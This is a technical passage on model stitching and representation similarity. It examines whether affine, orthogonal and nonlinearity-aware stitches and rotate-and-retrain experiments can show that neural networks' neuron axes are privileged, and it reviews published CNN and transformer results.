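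$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On its own, the first would suggest that the neurons already match, the second that they match in reverse order, and the third that they do not match at all.

A trained network can also keep its accuracy when a stitch substantially changes its activations. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself, starting from the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged. They then trained the stitch to preserve accuracy while lowering the CKA similarity between the stitched and original activations. The similarity fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. When they stitched separately trained ResNets in the usual way, the similarity averaged 0.92. CKA ignores rotations, so the trained stitch was not simply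 a rotation.

The data can also leave the matrix undetermined. Suppose one sender neuron is always twice as active as another, so that their activations are $(t, 2t)$, and the receiver needs $t$. The row $(0.2, 0.4)$ gives the right answer, since $0.2t + 0.8t = t$, and so does the row $(0, 0.5)$. Least squares with the pseudoinverse gives the first, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights, while an L1 penalty favours the second. The fitting method therefore determines whether the same activations produce a mixture of two neurons or a match with a single neuron.

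Lenc and Vedaldi studied a case in which the correct matrix is known, using HOG, a hand-designed image description that records the directions of edges in each small cell of an image. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only reorders its HOG values, so the correct map is a permutation. With 1,000 training images, neither ordinary least squares nor a version that penalizes large squared entries recovered this permutation. A method that allowed only a few nonzero entries per row predicted the rotated images' HOG values without error.

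Because of local minima, separate training runs may also end at different good matrices. A dense stitch matrix is weak evidence against matching neurons, since a sparser one might have worked just as well. A matrix close to a permutation would be much better evidence for matching neurons, provided it worked on new data and no equally sparse matrix worked for a rotated sender.

### How much a successful stitch proves

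Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches in small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when they led from a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. Balogh and Jelasity turned this into a test by searching, for each layer of a network, for the layer whose activations gave the highest accuracy when stitched in its place. The best match should be the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same architecture.

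The experiment used ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would pick the right block 12.5% of the time in the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time in the transformers, which have twelve.

| Correct identifications | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Within one network, task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% |
| Within one network, direct matching | 100% | 100% |
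| Between two networks, task loss matching | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Between two networks, direct matching | 66.4% | 11.9% |

To check whether unfamiliar activations were the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the activations of ordinary images from those of unrelated ones. The detectors could separate most task-trained stitched activations from the receiver's own, often completely, even though the stitched models were usually very accurate. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and training started from the identity. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the stitched activations as ordinary.

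This is a serious objection to measuring similarity by the accuracy of a task-trained stitch, but it is less of a problem for the narrower claim that the sender has usable information. A late layer has already done much to separate the classes, so it is not surprising that an earlier part of the network can use its output. When many layers score close to 100%, tiny differences decide which comes first. Balogh and Jelasity themselves still accept a failure of task training as evidence against a match, because a method this permissive should find one if it exists.

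Direct matching is stricter, but with an unrestricted affine map it is just as insensitive to the sender's neuron axes, because rotating the sender's activations does not change the set of outputs the stitch can produce.

The experiments by Smith and colleagues are more damaging because they show that stitching can succeed even when the two networks use different features of the input. The researchers put handwritten MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds and trained some ResNet-18s to recognize the digit and others the colour. They then trained stitches on images in which each digit had its own background colour, so either cue gave the right answer. When they stitched senders that had learned only colour into a receiver that had learned only digits, the stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone at all five cuts.

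A colour network might still pass on some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits. They trained new senders on plain coloured images and stitched them into a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. They trained the stitch only on plain colours too, with the ten colours standing for the ten classes. The stitched model was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. They then replaced the sender's output with random vectors, grouped into one noisy cluster per class. These worked in the digit receiver too. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the clusters gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two cuts but 96.6% at the third and 100% after that.

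Smith and colleagues think that clustering is the main reason. Late layers tend to cluster images of the same class, and an affine map can send ten points in general position to any ten targets if the space has at least nine dimensions. At a late cut, the stitch can therefore move each cluster to where the receiver assigns the required class, regardless of which property formed the cluster. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they made the random clusters noisier and harder to separate. They also successfully stitched a digit network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked best at the later cuts.

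In most of these experiments, the stitch learned a task that the receiver had never been trained on. It learned from the training labels where to send each cluster, so part of the success is due to the stitch. But the first experiment, with both cues present, follows the usual procedure and is enough to show that a low penalty does not mean shared features.

Smith and colleagues go further and argue that neither success nor failure supports any meaningful conclusion, which seems too strong. When they stitched a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network, accuracy fell from the receiver's 76% to 49% at the best cut, whereas stitches in the other direction succeeded at several cuts. A low penalty at a late cut shows that the sender separates the classes well enough for an affine map and the rest of the receiver to tell them apart, but not how the sender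 separates them.

### Testing for shared cues

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tries to fix this by changing the images used to train the stitch. For each ordinary image $x$, the method starts from random noise and adjusts it over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for $x$. The resulting image, $x'$, need not look like $x$. The stitch is trained on these images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and tested on ordinary images.

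If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the stitch gets sensible targets. But if the sender classifies images by the colour of a few pixels, $x'$ has to reproduce only those pixels and is little more than noise to a receiver that recognizes objects. The stitch then learns the receiver's response to that noise, which is no use on real images. This comparison works only if the targets come from the receiver. If they were the true labels of the original images, the receiver's response to $x'$ would play no part in training.

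The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the receiver and four kinds of sender: the receiver itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network trained without labels, and a network trained on images with coloured pixels that revealed the class. The score was the agreement between the stitched model's output probabilities and the receiver's. With ordinary training, all four senders reached high agreement at the deep cuts. With the new images, agreement declined with depth more steeply for each successive sender in the list, and quickly fell to chance for the pixel sender.

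The method also made stitches less likely to use cues that neither network had learned. When the stitch's training images contained pixels that gave away the class, ordinary stitches between an ImageNet sender and a CIFAR-10 receiver used them. The new method greatly reduced this, often to almost nothing. It also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), which had looked similar under ordinary stitching.

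These results support the method as a test for shared cues, with some reservations. There is no independent measure of true similarity, so this support depends on the reasonable expectation that a pixel detector should score badly. Ordinary networks can also respond differently to strange images even if they use much the same cues on natural ones, which would lower the score. The method also failed a basic check on a larger vision transformer when the targets were the receiver's output probabilities. Training did not find a good stitch between the network and itself, although the identity map would have been a perfect one.

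The repair does nothing to detect privileged axes. Suppose we replace the sender with a copy whose activations are $Qf_{\le i}(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation. For any two images,

$$f_{\le i}(x') = f_{\le i}(x) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Qf_{\le i}(x') = Qf_{\le i}(x).$$

The same images $x'$ therefore match $x$ for both senders, even when the match is only approximate, because a rotation does not change distances. The receiver's responses to those images are also the same, and the stitch can cancel $Q$ as before, so the best achievable score does not change. The method compares which inputs produce similar activations in each network, and that does not depend on the coordinates in which either network's activations are written. As long as the stitch can be any affine map, changing the training images cannot make the score depend on the sender's neuron axes.

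## Orthogonal-only stitching

An orthogonal stitch can only rotate or reflect the sender's activations. Its matrix satisfies $M^{\top}M = I$, so it preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. Orthogonal stitching is therefore a stricter comparison than affine stitching, but it is no better at detecting a privileged basis because it still allows every rotation.

### Fitting the best rotation

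Statisticians call direct matching with an orthogonal map the orthogonal Procrustes problem. To see why its solution is the $UV^{\top}$ given earlier, expand the squared mismatch between the stitched activations $AM$ and the receiver's activations $B$:

$$\lVert AM - B \rVert^2 = \lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^{\top}A^{\top}B),$$

where the first term is $\lVert A \rVert^2$ because $M$ preserves lengths. Only the trace depends on $M$, so the best stitch is the one that makes it largest. With the singular value decomposition $A^{\top}B = USV^{\top}$, the trace becomes

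$$\mathrm{tr}(M^{\top}USV^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(KS) = \sum_i s_i K_{ii}, \qquad K = V^{\top}M^{\top}U.$$

The singular values $s_i$ are never negative, and no entry of the orthogonal matrix $K$ exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when $K$ is the identity, which gives $M = UV^{\top}$.

For example, suppose that on four inputs the sender's activations are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the receiver's are $(0,2)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(1,0)$. The receiver's points are the sender's after a quarter turn and a twofold stretch along the vertical axis. Then

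$$A^{\top}B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This stitch sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$. It recovers the quarter turn but not the stretch, so its output is half the correct length on two of the four inputs. Unrestricted least squares fits all four points exactly.

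The formula applies only to direct matching. To train an orthogonal stitch on the task loss, a researcher has to keep the matrix orthogonal during gradient descent, for example by replacing it with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every step. The orthogonal fits reported below all use direct matching.

### The sender's axes still do not matter

Suppose we rotate the sender, so that its activations are $AQ$ instead of $A$. The matrix to decompose becomes

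$$(AQ)^{\top}B = (Q^{\top}U)\,S\,V^{\top},$$

and the fitted stitch becomes $Q^{\top}UV^{\top}$. Applied to the rotated activations it gives $AQQ^{\top}UV^{\top} = AUV^{\top}$, exactly the output from before the rotation. The earlier proof for task loss matching carries over too, since $MQ^{-1}$ is orthogonal whenever $M$ and $Q$ are.

An orthogonal stitch tests whether two networks arrange their inputs in the same shape. For two layers of equal width, an orthogonal $M$ with $AM = B$ exists exactly when

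$$AA^{\top} = BB^{\top}.$$

Each entry of these matrices is the dot product of the activation vectors for a pair of inputs, so the matrices determine the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. Rotating the coordinate system doesn't change the entries.

Unlike the affine penalty, the orthogonal penalty can change when we stretch the sender's activations, even if the network still computes the same function. For example, in a ReLU network we can multiply one neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The neurons still match the original ones one to one, but no orthogonal stitch can undo the change. A high orthogonal penalty is therefore not evidence that the neurons fail to match.

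### What the gaps between penalties measure

The difference between the best affine and the best orthogonal penalty shows how much stretching and shearing the receiver needs. It also includes the effects of shifts and changes in overall scale, which are less interesting, so researchers often remove them first. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), for example, combines the rotation with a single scale factor for the whole layer.

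Restricting the stitch further, from orthogonal maps to permutations, produces a gap that can have something to do with the neuron axes. A gap of zero would be informative, because it would mean that reordering the neurons works as well as any rotation. But a positive gap is what we should expect of almost any two networks, since the orthogonal family is far larger. It needs a rotation control. Let $O$ be the best orthogonal penalty, $P$ the best permutation penalty, and $P_Q$ the best permutation penalty after rotating the sender by $Q$. The rotation leaves $O$ unchanged, so it changes the gap by

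$$(P_Q - O) - (P - O) = P_Q - P.$$

The orthogonal penalty cancels out. Everything this comparison reveals about the axes comes from the two permutation stitches.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* measures a similar gap between permutation and rotation, using matching error instead of accuracy. It then applies independent component analysis, which chooses new axes from the statistics of the activations, and calculates what fraction of the gap this closes. A high fraction would mean that separately trained networks share axes that can be found from their activations alone, though those axes need not be the neurons.

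### Results on convolutional networks

Csiszárik and colleagues found that Procrustes stitches were as accurate as unrestricted least-squares stitches on later layers, though they report this in a single sentence without figures. The result suggests that stretching and shearing add little there. The Procrustes stitches may still have been inaccurate, because least squares itself failed at several cuts.

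*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares the features that feed the output layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average correlation between dimensions with the same index in two networks was 0.005 before Procrustes alignment and 0.902 after it. The networks evidently share much of their geometry, but the low initial correlation does not show that they differ by a rotation that mixes neurons. The correlation could also be near zero if one network were a copy of the other with its neurons shuffled, and Procrustes alignment would then recover the right order.

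Godfrey and colleagues compared orthogonal maps with scaled permutations directly, using similarity scores instead of stitched accuracy. To score scaled permutations, they divided each channel's activations by their overall size, found the best one-to-one pairing, and converted the remaining distance $\delta$ between the $d$ paired channels into $1 - \delta/(2\sqrt{d})$. These are the averages for 32 pairs of small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10:

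| Layer | Scaled permutation | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Unrelated channels would score 0.29 on the permutation scale, so the scores are not percentages of matching neurons. Inverting the formula gives an average cosine similarity between paired channels of about 0.71 for a score of 0.62, and about 0.38 for a score of 0.44.

Godfrey and colleagues reasonably explain the higher orthogonal scores by noting that the orthogonal family is larger, but the size of the gap is unreliable. When they repeated the measurement on networks with 512 channels in every layer, the orthogonal score was lower than the permutation score at two of the four layers (0.67 against 0.76 at layer 6, and 0.54 against 0.57 at layer 10). This could not happen if both scores used the same scale, because every permutation is also an orthogonal map. It probably happened because only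 the permutation score rescales each channel separately. Even on a common scale, the gap would not be evidence about privileged axes without a rotation control.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) avoids part of this problem by scoring linear, orthogonal and permutation-like maps with the same measure, the average correlation between each neuron's predicted and actual responses.

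### Translating between pretrained models

The most extensive stitching results come from Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*. They trained a linear classifier on the final representations of each pretrained image and text model. They then connected each model to the other models' classifiers with a map fitted only to activations on a set of shared inputs, called anchors. The table shows average scores over all combinations, where 1 is perfect. TREC and DBpedia are text classification tasks, and the others are image datasets.

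| Dataset | Original pairing | No map | Affine | Linear | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The orthogonal map sometimes beats the affine one, although every orthogonal map is also affine, so the difference must come from how the maps were fitted. Maiorca and colleagues trained the affine map by gradient descent, which may not find the best solution, and used about as many anchors as the representations have dimensions. With so little data, an unrestricted map can fit the anchors almost perfectly and still do worse on new inputs. Such overfitting probably also explains why linear least squares came last of the three.

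Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these models is mostly orthogonal. As further support, they report that scores improved or fell only slightly when they replaced each least-squares matrix with an orthogonal one derived from it. This holds for most of the image datasets, but the score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on MNIST and from 0.74 to 0.57 on TREC.

Their maps were also not purely orthogonal. Before fitting, they standardized every coordinate to mean zero and variance one, and this step depends on the axes. For example, if two independent neurons have standard deviations 3 and 1, standardizing them turns an elongated cloud of points into a round one. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 5 and their correlation is 0.8, so standardizing shrinks the cloud but leaves it elongated. Rotating the sender could therefore have changed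 these scores. The receiver was a linear classifier, which has no special axes, so any such change would have come from the preprocessing.

In another version of the experiment, Maiorca and colleagues scaled each activation vector to length one instead of standardizing it. This scaling does not depend on the axes. The orthogonal map scored 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.93 and 0.69 for the affine map, so standardization does not explain the similarity in geometry, at least for image models. On DBpedia, the orthogonal score fell from 0.66 to 0.60, and they suggest that text models store more information in the lengths of their vectors.

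Orthogonal maps even worked between text and image models. On a dataset of news articles with photographs, some classifiers trained on image representations were more accurate when given translated text representations instead. The method did not require the neurons of the two models to match, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they would.

Maiorca and colleagues got a slightly different result when they stitched autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, in pairs that differed only in their random seed. On MNIST, the translated representations had an average cosine similarity to the receiving model's representations of 0.94 with an affine map and 0.90 with an orthogonal one. They conclude that rotations are not enough here, but the difference in reconstruction error between the two maps was small, at 0.01 or less on all four datasets.

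### Relative representations

A related method removes rotations without fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed list of anchor inputs. If $e_x$ is the network's activation vector for input $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation is

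$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big).$$

With $e_x = (3,1)$ and anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cosines are about $(0.95, 0.32)$. The 53-degree rotation used earlier moves $e_x$ to $(1,3)$ and the anchors to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, but the cosines stay the same, as they do when all the vectors are doubled. Adding $(1,1)$ to all three original vectors changes the cosines to $(1.00, 0.80)$. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization inside common networks to keep activations roughly centred.

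For stitching, the receiver's late layers are trained on relative representations. They can then take input from any other network that has processed the same anchors, whatever its width. On TREC, stitching different language models this way gave an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 76, compared with 21 for stitching without translation and 88 for unstitched models that used relative representations. The losses were larger among four image models on ImageNet, where stitched scores ranged from 31 to 62 and unstitched ones from 73 to 82. Separately trained models therefore share many but not all of their angles.

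These results don't settle whether the neuron axes are privileged, because a network and its rotated copy have identical relative representations. The late layers therefore receive the same input from both. Each coordinate of these representations corresponds to an anchor input, not to a neuron. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes a variant that, if "whitened" has its usual meaning, is also unaffected by stretches and shears. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of centred activations, the whitened inner product $e_x^{\top}C^{-1}e_a$ is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the activations.

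García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) instead adapted the method to the symmetries of activation functions in *Relative Representations*. Before taking cosines, they subtract the mean of a batch of activations and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Reordering the neurons, rescaling each one separately or shifting them all leaves the result unchanged, so the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron described above would not affect it. However, the result is no longer exactly unchanged by rotations, so it can depend on the neuron axes.

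They argue that little is lost in high dimensions because, for any given rotation of a random vector, some reordering of the vector's coordinates gives nearly the same result. But the right reordering differs between vectors. A reordering preserves cosines only if the same one is applied to the input and the anchors, so approximate invariance to rotation does not follow.

They tested the method on a small sample of product reviews in English and French, using language models fine-tuned separately for each language. When an English classifier received representations from a French model, the F1 score was 50, compared with 31 for the original relative representations. The French model scored 51 with its own classifier, so stitching lowered F1 by only one point.

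This gain may not come from accounting for the symmetries of activation functions, because the original method was already failing before any stitching. It scored 24 when both halves were English, while a model without relative representations scored 58. The normalization also centres the activations, which could help by itself, because if all activation vectors share a large offset, their cosines are all close to 1 and distinguish inputs poorly. García-Castellanos and colleagues did not test centring separately from rescaling each coordinate. They also did not repeat the experiment with a random rotation before the normalization, which would have shown whether the gain depended on the neuron axes.

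## Placing a nonlinearity after the stitch

An affine or orthogonal stitch can cancel a rotation of the sender because nothing comes between the rotation and the stitch. If a ReLU comes between them, the stitch generally can't undo the rotation, but it can still undo a reordering of the neurons. This difference makes it possible to test whether a network depends on its neuron axes, provided that the nonlinearity is in the right place.

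### Which maps pass through a nonlinearity

Godfrey and colleagues call the set of maps that can pass through a nonlinearity its intertwiner group. Let $\sigma$ act separately on each of $n$ coordinates. An invertible matrix $A$ belongs to the group if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathbb{R}^n.$$

If applying $A$ before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying $B$ after it, the next layer can cancel the change by replacing its weights $W$ with $WB^{-1}$. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ correspond to $B_1$ and $B_2$ in this way, then $A_1A_2$ corresponds to $B_1B_2$, and $A_1^{-1}$ to $B_1^{-1}$, so the matrices $A$ with this property form a group.

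With a ReLU, for instance, let $A$ swap two neurons and double one of them:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ turns $(3, -2)$ into $(-2, 6)$, and the ReLU then gives $(0, 6)$. Applying the ReLU first gives $(3, 0)$, which $A$ also turns into $(0, 6)$. Here $B = A$.

To find the whole group for the ReLU, suppose that row $i$ of $A$ had two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Keep $z_j$ positive. On the right-hand side of the definition, output $i$ changes with $z_j$ at the constant rate $b_{ij}$, whatever the other coordinates are. On the left-hand side, output $i$ is

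$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{ij}z_j + a_{ik}z_k + \dots).$$

We can change $z_k$ to make this sum positive, which makes the rate $a_{ij}$, or negative, which makes it zero. The two rates cannot both equal $b_{ij}$, because $a_{ij}$ is not zero. Each row therefore has only one nonzero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. So $A$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number.

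That number must be positive. If $A$ multiplied a coordinate by $-2$, an input of $-1$ would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$ on the left, but the right-hand side would be 0 because it is a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. Any positive factor is allowed, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for $a > 0$. The intertwiner group of the ReLU therefore consists of exactly the scaled permutations.

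Godfrey and colleagues prove a similar result for any continuous nonlinear $\sigma$ that is differentiable except at finitely many points. Every member of the group reorders the neurons and multiplies each one by its own factor, and $\sigma$ determines only which factors are allowed.

| Function | Maps $A$ that pass through | Form $B$ after the function |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | every invertible matrix | the same |
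| ReLU | scaled permutations | the same |
| LeakyReLU | scaled permutations | the same |
| Sigmoid | permutations | the same |
| GELU | permutations | the same |
| Square, $x^2$ | reorderings with any nonzero factors | the same, with each factor squared |

The LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. When the slope is 1, it becomes the identity, and every invertible matrix can pass through it. The GELU, a smooth function that resembles the ReLU, commutes with rescaling only approximately. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied normally distributed inputs by a large factor $\lambda$, the typical gap between $\mathrm{GELU}(\lambda x)$ and $\lambda\,\mathrm{GELU}(x)$ was about $0.127\lambda$, or roughly 18% of the typical size of the output.

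The definition does not allow a constant after the nonlinearity, although the next layer has one. Allowing a constant would add sign flips to the sigmoid's group, since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$ and the next layer can undo a flip by changing both its weights and its constant. It would not enlarge the ReLU's group, and the group for each of these nonlinearities would still exclude transformations that mix neurons.

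The group is now a common way to describe a network's symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses it to connect the symmetries of weights with those of activations, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) adopts it for plain multilayer networks.

### How the ReLU group determines the neuron axes

The ReLU group also has a geometric description. The positive half of each neuron axis is a ray from the origin. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the group consists of exactly the invertible maps that send this set of $n$ rays to itself. Conversely, they prove that if the group sends some finite set of rays to itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in either the positive or the negative direction.

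The ray through $(1, 1)$ shows why other directions are excluded. Doubling the first neuron moves it to the ray through $(2, 1)$, tripling moves it to the ray through $(3, 1)$, and so on, so no finite set can contain all of these rays. Rescaling leaves the ray through $(1, 0)$ in place, and reordering can only move it to another neuron axis.

Someone who knew only which linear maps pass through the ReLU could therefore find the neuron axes. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that the architecture privileges them. The converse depends on rescaling, so it does not extend to the sigmoid or the GELU. Without rescaling, the group contains only the finitely many permutations of $n$ neurons. These send any ray to only finitely many others, so every direction belongs to some finite set that the group preserves. The sigmoid and the GELU still act along the neuron axes, but their groups alone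 do not identify those axes. The theorem also implies nothing about what a trained neuron represents.

### Why a rotation cannot pass

The 53-degree rotation used earlier,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

mixes two neurons, so it is not in the ReLU group. Its effect on three pre-activations is as follows.

| $z$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | $Qz$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(Qz)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
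| $(-1, 0.5)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ | $(-1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(-1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-0.2, -1.1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(-0.5, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.5, -1)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ |

Without the rotation, the ReLU gives different outputs for $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, but with the rotation both outputs are $(0, 0)$. The later layers then receive the same input for both points, so retraining them cannot recover the difference.

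The last row shows that a rotation can also preserve a difference that the original layer loses. Without the rotation, $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -1)$ both become $(0, 0)$, but with it they remain distinct. A rotated layer therefore passes on different information, not necessarily less, though that information may be less useful for the task.

A rotation can be hard to undo even when no information is lost. A LeakyReLU with slope 0.1 turns the first two rotated vectors into $(-0.1, -0.05)$ and $(-0.02, -0.11)$, which are still different. But its intertwiner group is the same as the ReLU's, so no matrix placed after it restores the original activations for every input. The later layers would have to reverse the LeakyReLU, rotate back and apply it again, and they need their nonlinearities for the task.

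### Why a free stitch before the ReLU is not a test

An affine stitch would not detect privileged axes even if a ReLU came right after it. The stitch cancels the rotation before the ReLU acts, and the sender's last linear step can absorb the stitch, as with the cuts before the ReLU discussed earlier. In the example above, the rotated sender outputs $(-1, -0.5)$. A stitch with $M = Q^{-1}$ turns this back into $(-1, 0.5)$, and the ReLU gives $(0, 0.5)$, as it would have without the rotation.

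Rotating the receiver's activations also fails to show whether its axes are privileged. If the rotation comes before the receiver's first ReLU, the stitch cancels it in advance. If it comes after that ReLU, it harms performance when the later weights stay frozen but not when they are changed to compensate, and this is true whether or not the axes are privileged.

A test therefore needs a fixed rotation before the nonlinearity, with everything trainable after it. Let $z(x)$ be the pre-activations that the frozen early layers produce for input $x$, and let $g_\theta$ be the later layers, with trainable weights $\theta$. The comparison is between

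$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(\sigma(Qz(x)))\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(\sigma(z(x)))\big).$$

If we replace $Q$ with a scaled permutation $A$, the two minima are equal for a ReLU network, because the next layer's weights can change to $WA^{-1}$. With a rotation, the minima can differ, and the difference measures how much the later layers benefit from the original axes.

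We could rotate the sender's pre-activations, apply its ReLU, and train an affine stitch from the result to a frozen receiver. The earlier invariance proof does not apply here because it assumed that the change of coordinates came directly before the stitch, and now the ReLU comes between them.

### The two rotate-and-retrain experiments

Godfrey and colleagues ran such a test on the Myrtle CNN, a five-layer network without skip connections. They left out batch normalization to stay close to their theory. The network reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After 50 passes through the training data, they multiplied the channels' pre-activations in one layer by a random matrix. The matrix was either orthogonal or a permutation scaled by random positive factors. They then froze that layer and all earlier ones, and retrained the rest for another 50 passes.

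Over ten trials, accuracy fell significantly less after scaled permutations than after orthogonal maps. The scaled permutations serve as a check on the retraining. Some setting of the later weights would undo them perfectly, so any accuracy lost in that condition is due to the retraining not finding those weights.

Brown and colleagues ran the rotation test described earlier on a Myrtle CNN with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated one layer at a time, retraining the network after each rotation before applying the next. The errors grew with depth and were similar to those with frozen random weights.

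Damage from several rotations can accumulate in this procedure, but that doesn't fully explain the results. When Brown and colleagues froze only one layer at a time, the error still rose significantly, and again rose more at deeper layers.

The similarity to random weights makes sense, because each neuron in a rotated layer computes a random mixture of what the trained neurons computed. If a layer's starting weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, rotating them does not change their distribution, so rotating an untrained layer should not hurt performance on average. A rotation can only remove the advantage of trained weights over random ones, and in this experiment it removed roughly all of it.

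The random-weight baseline is important for interpreting a small penalty. Brown and colleagues found that the first few layers resisted rotation better than later ones. But random weights also work fairly well in the early layers of a vision network, so training had added less accuracy for a rotation to remove. Suppose a network scores 92%, falls to 80% after a rotation, and scores 78% with random weights. The rotation removed 12 of the 14 points that training those layers had added. If random weights scored 91%, even a rotation that removed the whole advantage would lower the score by only one point.

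These experiments show that a randomly chosen basis works much worse than the one the network learned, even after retraining. Other bases may still work well, since separately trained networks perform about equally well without matching neuron for neuron. Both studies used versions of the same small network on the same dataset, so the size of the effect in other networks and on other datasets is uncertain.

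### Freezing, controls and width

Freezing the rotated layer is essential. Suppose its weights are $V$ before the rotation and $QV$ after it. If they remain trainable, gradient descent can turn them back into $V$, and the later layers do not have to change. The network would then recover fully even though its axes are privileged.

For the same reason, training a network from scratch with a fixed rotation before each ReLU would not be an equivalent test. The weights before the rotation can learn to include its inverse, so the network can still compute the same functions. Training transformers with built-in rotations, as Elhage and colleagues did, also leaves the weights on both sides of each rotation free to adapt.

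The natural control is to put the same rotation after the nonlinearity. The next layer then receives $Q\sigma(z)$ instead of $\sigma(Qz)$, and replacing $W$ with $WQ^{-1}$ restores the original function exactly. The matrix, the frozen layers and the retraining are the same in both cases, so any remaining loss comes from the difficulty of learning the new weights. Subtracting this loss from the penalty for rotating before the ReLU would give a better estimate of how much the axes matter.

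Neither study included this control. The scaled permutations of Godfrey and colleagues partly serve the same purpose, but they keep each channel's signal intact, so they may be easier to undo than a rotation that mixes every channel with every other.

In the Myrtle CNN, max-pooling follows three of the four ReLUs and, like the ReLU, treats each channel separately. The control would therefore have to apply its rotation after the pooling, because otherwise the next weights could not undo it. Pooling may also account for part of the rotation penalty in the published experiments. This doesn't weaken the conclusion that the neuron axes matter, but the ReLU may not be the only reason they do.

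In a ResNet, the control usually fails even without pooling, because the skip path carries the rotated activations to another ReLU with no weights in between to undo the rotation.

A wide network may recover from a rotation even though its ReLUs privilege the neuron axes. For example, a layer might have 64 neurons whose pre-activations depend on only two underlying variables. After a random rotation, each neuron responds to some combination of those variables, and about half of the neurons are active on a typical input. Any two active neurons that respond to different combinations determine both variables. The rotation therefore destroys no information on such inputs, and the later layers can still compute what they need.

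Even a single linear step might nearly restore the original activations, because a weighted sum of many random ReLU neurons can approximate a wide range of functions of two variables. Rotation penalties are therefore likely to be small when a layer has many more neurons than its signal has dimensions. Having more neurons also improves the random-weight baseline, so a study comparing networks of different widths would need to repeat that baseline at each width.

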